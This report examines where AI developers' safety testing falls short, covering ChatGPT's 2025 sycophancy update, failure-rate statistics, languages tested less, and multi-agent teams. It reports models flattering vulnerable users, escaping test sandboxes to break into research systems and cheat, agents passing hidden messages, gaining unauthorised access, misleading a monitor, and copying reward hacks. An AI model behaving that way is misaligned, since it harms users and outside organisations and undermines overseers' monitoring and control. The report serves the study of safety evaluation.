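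One would expect this pattern from companies that pay more attention to harm they might suffer than to harm they might cause. But part of it could arise because companies in some sectors write more about AI. Companies in the information sector, such as Tencent and Salesforce, acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks, while no other sector averaged more than 3.0. Experts also considered the information sector one of the most vulnerable. If its companies write more about AI, they will mention more risks overall, including those they are vulnerable to.

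Companies mentioned the most serious risks no more often than other risks. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged that AI might concentrate power in a few hands, or that competition might lead developers to release unsafe systems. Only four acknowledged that AI could acquire abilities that enable mass harm. Saeri and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier findings that companies disclose threats to their own finances and neglect harms to the public.

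The survey's evidence dates from early 2026, and only 16 of the 173 companies the researchers reached responded to a request for corrections or missing documents. Anthropic's prospectus, published that October, warns of catastrophe for humanity, so a survey that included it would have found at least one leading developer acknowledging extreme risks.

### Which gaps follow exposure?

If commercial exposure causes a gap, universities and nonprofits that build models should have a smaller one. Reuel and colleagues' average scores for release reports allow a rough check, though the samples are very uneven, with 155 releases from companies, 12 from nonprofits and 8 from universities.

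| Social impact | Companies | Universities | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Sensitive content | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Unequal performance | 0.70 | 1.62 | 0.25 |
| Environmental costs | 0.59 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Privacy | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Financial costs | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Labour | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Environmental impact fits the commercial explanation best. Many developers published estimates in 2022, so they had workable methods, and universities and nonprofits scored more than twice as high as companies. The difference remained when Reuel and colleagues controlled for whether a model was open for others to download.

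Even so, this is a gap in publication and probably not a blind spot, because a company that spends heavily on computing has a good idea of how much it uses without having to test for it. Emissions are harder to work out, since one interviewee pointed out that some suppliers won't say where their data centres are.

Privacy scores were low for every kind of developer, which Reuel and colleagues attribute to a lack of reliable methods. That can't be the whole explanation, because outsiders produced 162 entries on privacy. Low commercial exposure explains the scores even less well, because a company that ranked failures by cost would test for data leaks early.

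A company may test for a failure because it could be costly, then decide not to publish the results for the same reason. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed records of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation are liabilities that no company wants to advertise. Copyright may be a similar case. AI developers faced nearly 30 lawsuits over it, yet the five companies had only two papers on the subject.

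The gap in reporting on labour is hard to assign to any one cause. Companies, universities and nonprofits all scored close to zero, which suggests inattention or a lack of agreed methods. One interviewee thought the subject deserved more attention. But outsiders also can't find out whom a company hires to label data, or what it pays them, unless the company tells them. The scores for bias and unequal performance follow no consistent pattern. Companies scored higher than both other groups on bias, but between universities and nonprofits on unequal performance.

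None of these surveys can show how well developers test for misalignment or attempts to evade oversight. Reuel and colleagues read system cards but didn't score them on those subjects. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, as did Saeri and colleagues. Prandi and colleagues studied benchmarks that weren't designed to test for either.

Flattery is just as difficult to classify. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Together, these subjects made up about 0.4% of the papers from companies and about the same share of those from universities. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, so commercial exposure isn't needed to explain such a low figure. But only the companies hold records of millions of real conversations, which would show how often a model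 flatters its users. Universities may therefore have neglected the subject for lack of data, while companies that had the data may have had no reason to study it.

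## Why did OpenAI's tests miss ChatGPT's flattery?

In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk and flattery was against its own rules for its models. Some expert testers felt that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. A company that ranks failures by how much money they cost will tend to miss flattery, because praise can make people use a chatbot more until they start to complain.

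### What an update had to pass

A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company reviewed updates. (Sycophancy is a model's habit of flattering its users and agreeing with them.) Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to score the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the model. Safety evaluations tested for dangerous answers. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage.

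OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. These mostly tested for harm by malicious users, though they also covered subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI measured hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track progress. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and a change to the personality of a year-old model didn't obviously qualify.

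Flattery usually harms ordinary customers who ask sincere questions, so tests built around attackers will miss it. Microsoft's red team, however, had already tested how a chatbot responds to someone in distress.

OpenAI knew about the problem. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic" (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025). OpenAI researchers were also studying how models mirror their users and how users come to rely on them, but this work wasn't yet part of the launch process. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

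Early research on flattery covered only part of the problem. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2023 description by the researcher Sam Bowman, in which a model answers subjective questions to suit the user's stated beliefs. A model could pass a test for that and still tell someone that quitting a job tomorrow is a wonderful idea. OpenAI could have built on the existing methods, but it would have had to extend them.

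### Training for approval

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

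The A/B test then judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well, and the test couldn't detect anything that approval didn't reflect. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The product team had come to see that return rate as an important measure of success.

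More trial users probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI catch the flattery. In experiments published in *Science* (Cheng et al., 2026), people discussed real conflicts in their lives with an AI model. Flattery made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Participants also rated the flattering answers as higher in quality and were more inclined to use the model again, according to a preprint of the study (Cheng, 2025). An A/B test would record the good ratings and return visits, but not a user's failure to apologise to a friend.

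When flattery raises usage, missing it is profitable for a while, so a company that considered only the short term would not test for it, however large its budget. The mistake eventually harmed OpenAI, so its long-term interests favoured testing for flattery.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, called Model Behavior, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts may be true if staff noticed a problem that nobody had asked them to look for.

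Flattery was therefore only partly a blind spot. OpenAI had no specific test for it, but testers came across it anyway, and managers had to decide whether the testers' unease should outweigh good scores and happy users. OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. A flattery score would at least have given the uneasy testers a measurement to support their concerns.

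### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law describes a more worrying case, in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

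On Sunday night, OpenAI tried to discourage flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said these problems could block a launch even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement, and even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, to give spot checks more weight and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

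But the restored version was also sycophantic. It dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback replaced the version that had caused an outcry with one that flattered users less conspicuously. The blogger Sean Goedecke argued during the backlash that people had objected because the flattery was clumsy, and that companies still had an incentive to make it smoother.

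### What OpenAI started to look for

One of the first warnings came in March 2025, in emails that looked like praise. People wrote to Altman and other leaders about incredible conversations with a chatbot that they said understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. They weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

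Some employees had worried about this for years. In 2020, other companies were building products on OpenAI's models, including Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

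OpenAI also studied users' emotional wellbeing before the 2025 scandal. In autumn 2024, it worked with MIT to analyse survey responses from more than 4,000 users and run a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more. But the result should have made OpenAI cautious about treating more frequent use as a sign that users were doing well.

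Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August. His conversations began before the April update, so the update can't be the whole explanation.

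On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which had long covered suicide and self-harm. It also estimated the shares of users affected. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of those shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, and the table does the same for emotional reliance.

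| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Automated test score, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Reduction in undesired answers since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

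These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The groups overlap, and because such conversations are rare, a small change in how OpenAI detects them could greatly change the totals.

The automated scores exaggerate the improvement. For psychosis and mania, the share of failing answers fell from 73% to 8%. Clinicians found a much smaller improvement, even though they compared the October model with GPT-4o, which was older than the August model. OpenAI built the automated tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which lowered the starting scores. It also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so their figures are rough too, but probably a better guide.

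According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), neither of the two new tests existed when the August model launched. More than three months earlier, OpenAI had promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. It could still have relied on testers' judgement, as it had also promised, but it had no score for two of the most serious problems.

### Was release itself the test?

OpenAI may have tested for flattery and its effects only once they had hurt the company. It knew about the failure, and another developer had a test for it, but OpenAI added its own only after a public embarrassment. The tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies followed deaths, press investigations and a lawsuit.

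The order of events doesn't entirely fit this explanation. The MIT study came before the scandal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, before Raine's parents sued, it said it was already working on better measures of mental and emotional distress. So the lawsuit didn't start this work, though the publicity and the threat of further lawsuits may have sped it up. Researchers' interest had produced studies but hadn't changed what OpenAI tested before a launch.

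OpenAI argues in its defence that no set of tests will catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. Large numbers of people had only recently begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so a test written a year earlier might have covered the wrong questions. The company also noticed the problem within two days of completing the release and could replace the model for everyone, without the recall a car maker would need to fix a bad brake design.

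This defence works for failures that users notice and dislike and that a new version can undo, such as ridiculous praise for a cereal cafe. It doesn't work for deaths, and it works poorly for someone who has stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice, since restoring the old model doesn't put them back on the medication. Gradual harm is also hard to correct this way, because no particular update produces a burst of complaints. Some of the harm falls on people who may never have used ChatGPT and can't rate the responses that affect them, such as a husband whose wife has been told that she is right about every quarrel.

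To learn about harm from a release, someone also has to look for it. OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for distress in April 2025, and people experiencing delusions were more likely to send enthusiastic emails than complaints. OpenAI has since begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm, so the argument for learning through release is stronger now.

Commercial pressure to please users continued. Some customers found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the month OpenAI announced the new tests, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because users weren't connecting with the safer model. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

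Legal pressure also grew. The Japanese incident log *Remember Who Did What*, citing the Associated Press, records seven lawsuits from November 2025 that accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o early despite internal warnings about its flattery. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in October 2026. These are allegations, but defending against them is expensive whatever the courts decide. Even a developer that cared only about its own losses would now have a strong reason to test how its models treat vulnerable users, so the tests a developer runs today are weak evidence of its motives.

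### Flattery in 2026

AI models still flatter people. Cheng and colleagues found that when people asked for personal advice, models endorsed their actions 49% more often than human respondents did. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a February 2026 MIT News report, describes a study of two weeks of real conversations in which a short profile of the user in the model's memory increased agreeableness the most. OpenAI had seen memory worsen flattery in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Tests that start every conversation with a blank memory may therefore understate how much a model flatters its regular users.

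Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how much flattery varies by subject. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the company identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure and kept praise in proportion. It found flattery in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't.

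Anthropic concentrated on relationships because that subject had the largest number of flattering conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and, on these figures, about a third of the flattering ones. Choosing by number is a reasonable way to help the most people, but it gives less weight to spirituality, where the rate of flattery was highest. Several of the delusions that reporters and users have described involved spirits or divine missions, so a small number of spiritual conversations could include some of the most dangerous ones.

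Anthropic trained its next models on artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back. It then tested the new models on the openings of real conversations in which older versions had flattered someone. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and the rate also fell across all personal guidance. Anthropic cautions that it can't tell how much of this came from the new training data. The grader was also a Claude model, so it might share some of the habits it was used to detect.

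Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (2026, title translated) describes a Stanford study that repeated the original prompts for 50 well-known model behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had almost disappeared from the newer models, but flattery was one of three faults that had grown worse. Anthropic's more encouraging result can also be true, because it came from one company's models and from conversations chosen to expose a fault the company had tried to fix.

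System cards now cover parts of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user continues the conversation in response to the model's answers. The graders check every reply, so they can catch a model that responds well at first but gives in to the user later. The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, so it probably wouldn't penalize a reply that calls a hopeless business plan brilliant.

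Anthropic measures flattery directly. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less flattery than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both matters because a developer could reduce flattery by making its model unpleasant.

These tests apply only to the version the developer tried. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an April 2026 audit of ChatGPT-5 and ChatGPT-4o, used 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, both in the chat app and through the API that other software uses. It reports that behaviour through the API had completely reversed when the researchers tested it again two months later. Fixes can also depend on where people use a model. Claude Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai.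 A company that builds its own app on Fable 5 writes its own system prompt, so it would have to find and correct the problem itself.

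## Which deployment settings are tested least?

A model can pass its launch tests in an English-language chat app and still fail in Tagalog, in its developer's own research systems or in a team with other AI agents. Few or no customers would notice many of these failures. Commercial exposure may partly explain why languages such as Tagalog are tested less. It explains the gaps in testing internal systems and agent teams less well, because accidents during internal testing also surprised a government institute, and both companies and universities have only recently begun to study teams of agents.

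### What ten thousand clean tests rule out

Suppose a tester puts 10,000 questions to a model and it never fails. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 95% confidence, 10,000 clean tests are therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.03%. In a service with 800 million weekly users who each have one relevant conversation a week, that rate would mean failures for 240,000 people a week.

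This is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be zero. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than ten thousand different questions, and tests in English can't set an upper limit on the failure rate in Tagalog.

Testers can learn more by asking the same question many times. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 will almost certainly look safe to someone who asks once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a question's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. Much of the risk after release comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers try to forecast those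 probabilities. Engineers similarly estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records.

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each question in a sample.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of *n*, the number of questions among which one that dangerous should turn up.
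4. Extend the line to the number of questions that users will ask.

The straight line means that −ln *p* for the worst question shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 questions succeeds once in 100,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls by a fifth, from 11.5 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 5.9, so the worst of 100,000 questions should succeed about once in 360 tries, and the worst of a million about once in 110. A developer could make this forecast without seeing any failures in ordinary testing.

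Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time. Across all their sample sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The average error was about fiftyfold, though, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates of risk, which would falsely reassure a developer, occurred in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

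In a second experiment, closer to the problem of deployment settings, Jones and colleagues had Claude write 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the model's highest probability of choosing the bad answer with an average error of 5 percentage points, but the error was 14 points where the sample had contained no failure. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act.

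They also drew their test questions and their imagined deployment from the same source, and the deployment was at most a thousand times larger than the sample. The method can therefore extrapolate from a small sample of a setting to a much larger sample of the same setting, but it gives no information about a setting that testers left out.

### Languages with few paying users

Contreras (2026) writes in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* that most safety tools and benchmarks centre on English. Citing earlier research, he also warns that a model may behave safely in English and break the same rules in languages with less training text. He has a stake in the subject because his paper introduces Aymara AI, a tool that generates safety tests in several languages. His comparison of 20 models used 25 prompts for each of ten safety policies, and the examples in the paper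 are in English. A model that passed all 25 prompts on a policy could still break it 11% of the time in English, and the result would give no upper limit on the failure rate in any other language.

The 3/*n* rule shows what happens when a developer spreads tests across languages according to their commercial importance. Suppose half of a service's 800 million weekly users write in one large language and 4 million write in a small one. The developer runs 10,000 tests in all and sees no failures. It might give each language a share of the tests that matches its share of users. Or, if a speaker of the small language brings in a tenth of the average revenue, it might follow revenue instead. (The table uses the exact formula, since 3/*n* is too rough for very small samples.)

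| | Large language | Small language, tests by users | Small language, tests by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 400 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Clean tests | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Highest failure rate still possible | 0.06% | 5.8% | 45% |
| People affected each week at that rate | 240,000 | 230,000 | 1.8 million |

Allocating tests by number of users leaves about the same number of people at possible risk in each language, but a person who writes in the small language could face a failure rate almost a hundred times higher than someone who writes in the large one. Allocating tests by revenue leaves more people at possible risk in the small language than in the large one, even though the small language has a hundredth as many users.

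These limits assume the developer knew nothing about each language beforehand. If safety training in English carries over fully, the English results count for the small language too, and that language needs few tests of its own. A developer can check this by translating 300 of its English tests, since 300 tests without a failure would lower the limit to 1%. Translated tests would quickly reveal a large general drop in safety, but they may omit the slang that local teenagers use for drugs or the insults that matter in that country.

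Language models can now do most of this translation, so cost and the lack of a method seem poor excuses for leaving a widely used language untested. The problem isn't new either, since researchers have described it for years. Commercial exposure is a plausible cause, but it can't be the only one. Many English-centred benchmarks come from researchers who have no paying users in any language and test in English because they and their readers work in it. If a developer began testing in Swahili soon after signing a large Kenyan customer, that would be evidence that commercial exposure influenced its choice.

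### Models at work inside their developers

Developers also use their models in-house to write code, run experiments and take tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to measure what they could do. It had also tried to cut them off from the internet, but the models got past those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, largely to find ways to cheat on the test.

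Agents that were supposed to work separately also found a way to leave messages for one another. In these messages, they discussed 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which made up 93% of all the tasks discussed. Most of the agents already had the right answer by then, but wrongly believed that the grader required more.

Product testing would have been a poor way to find this behaviour. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no launch that a failed test could have blocked. Product tests also use the same instructions and safeguards that customers get. When OpenAI later recreated the situation, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold or more under ChatGPT's production setup. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a failure that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as many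 tests without a failure.

OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in much of its internal work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. In late May, staff had also seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand how significant this was. The behaviour was therefore only partly a blind spot, because someone had found some of it but the warning went no further.

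OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake at Irregular, an outside testing company, had left them connected. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records, confirmed a fourth incident, from January, and found no others as serious.

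Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. After a longer investigation, it changed its mind and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both habits, but the company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its boundaries.

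Once Anthropic built such a test, the failure was easy to find. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. At 80%, two runs would have had a 96% chance of exposing the problem. Anthropic is unsure how well its simulation represents real behaviour, but even a much lower rate would have shown up in a modest test. Nobody had thought of the test, so more testing time would have helped only if someone had used it to come up with the idea.

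Organisations without products made similar mistakes. According to figures carried by Euronext, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's agent took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's took two. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could work like real attackers. OpenAI (2026), in its account of tests by outside partners, adds that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use it. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

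AISI has no customers to lose, so its mistake supports the view that the danger was missed mainly because it was new. Testers had long treated exercises with fictional targets as low-risk, and that assumption became dangerous as models got better at hacking. Commercial exposure may still have influenced where the companies put their safeguards, since the strongest ones protected customer products. Cost mattered too, because isolating and monitoring research systems takes engineers and computing power.

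OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. Anthropic has added monitors that can block actions as they happen and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. Another of its new monitors, which reads records afterwards, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

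### Does the law reach a test?

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to "research, testing and development" of models that aren't yet on the market. This exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but the Act is unclear about what happens when a model leaves a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this didn't give enough legal certainty. If the exemption does cover such incidents, he thinks the law needs updating. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, argues that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

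The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On September 7, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had also sent a report on another case, in which a swarm of its agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). By December, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

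The outcome will affect what developers have a commercial reason to test. A fine of that size would make accidents during internal testing as expensive as many product failures. Under a broad reading of the exemption, developers would face only bad publicity and liability to the organisations their models broke into.

Developers may also come to use more models that they never sell. Anthropic's staff already use an unreleased system called Model 2 heavily for coding, other agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be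 released safely. The options they were debating included keeping future models for internal use only, according to Faisal's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (2026).

That option would protect customers and remove much of the commercial exposure they bring. It would do little about accidents like those of July, which involved models running inside tests. A developer that relied on launch tests would then have its most capable models in the setting those tests don't cover.

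### Many agents at once

The messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another changed how some of them behaved. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another posted what looked like permission. Others saw the same messages and refused to take part. Tests that run a single agent from a clean start can't show whether it will go along with such messages or refuse.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Honest agents could submit correct code, which would fail that test, or point out the fault. Cheating meant writing code to pass the faulty test, which was against the instructions.

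In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated as well, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

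Being in a team wasn't enough to cause cheating, since almost no agents cheated in large teams that started with an empty record. In one set of teams, though, a third of the agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams without it.

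Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one agent that always cheated. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so the cheating didn't persist in that setting.

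Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although by the 3/*n* rule its cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the task. His own tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

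An ordinary test of one product would have shown the 7% and missed the 94%. But a planted cheat is enough to trigger the problem, so a tester could probably find it with one agent and an invented record of teammates' work instead of a whole team. Such a test is easy to run once someone has thought of it.

The failures reported in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) are harder to reproduce with a single agent. The study compared one agent with a team of nine on the same jobs. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote part of the software. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

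No program could catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 patients in the final test without overspending. That would have meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, which comes to at least $1,445 per patient. Teams of agents usually chose to miss more cases rather than overspend. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

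The second job was to build a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to fix the harm they found. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4. However, another Claude model read the records for that analysis and had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgement. The explanation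 also fitted the news recommender less well.

Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The study covered only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the correct one. A hospital would probably agree about sepsis, where a missed case was fatal, but other customers might prefer the team's cheaper program.

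Commercial exposure is a weak explanation for the lack of tests on teams of agents. Companies pay for these teams, so they would notice many of the failures and complain to the developer. Anthropic's fellowship programme also supported the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Novelty is the better explanation for now, because agent teams have only recently come into wide use.

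The cost of testing may matter more as multi-agent teams become less new. Srinivasan and colleagues used the same model for every agent in a team. A developer that wanted to test every mix of five models in a team of nine would have 715 combinations, not counting the different ways to assign models to jobs. It would have to choose which to test, and the teams its largest customers use would be an obvious place to start.

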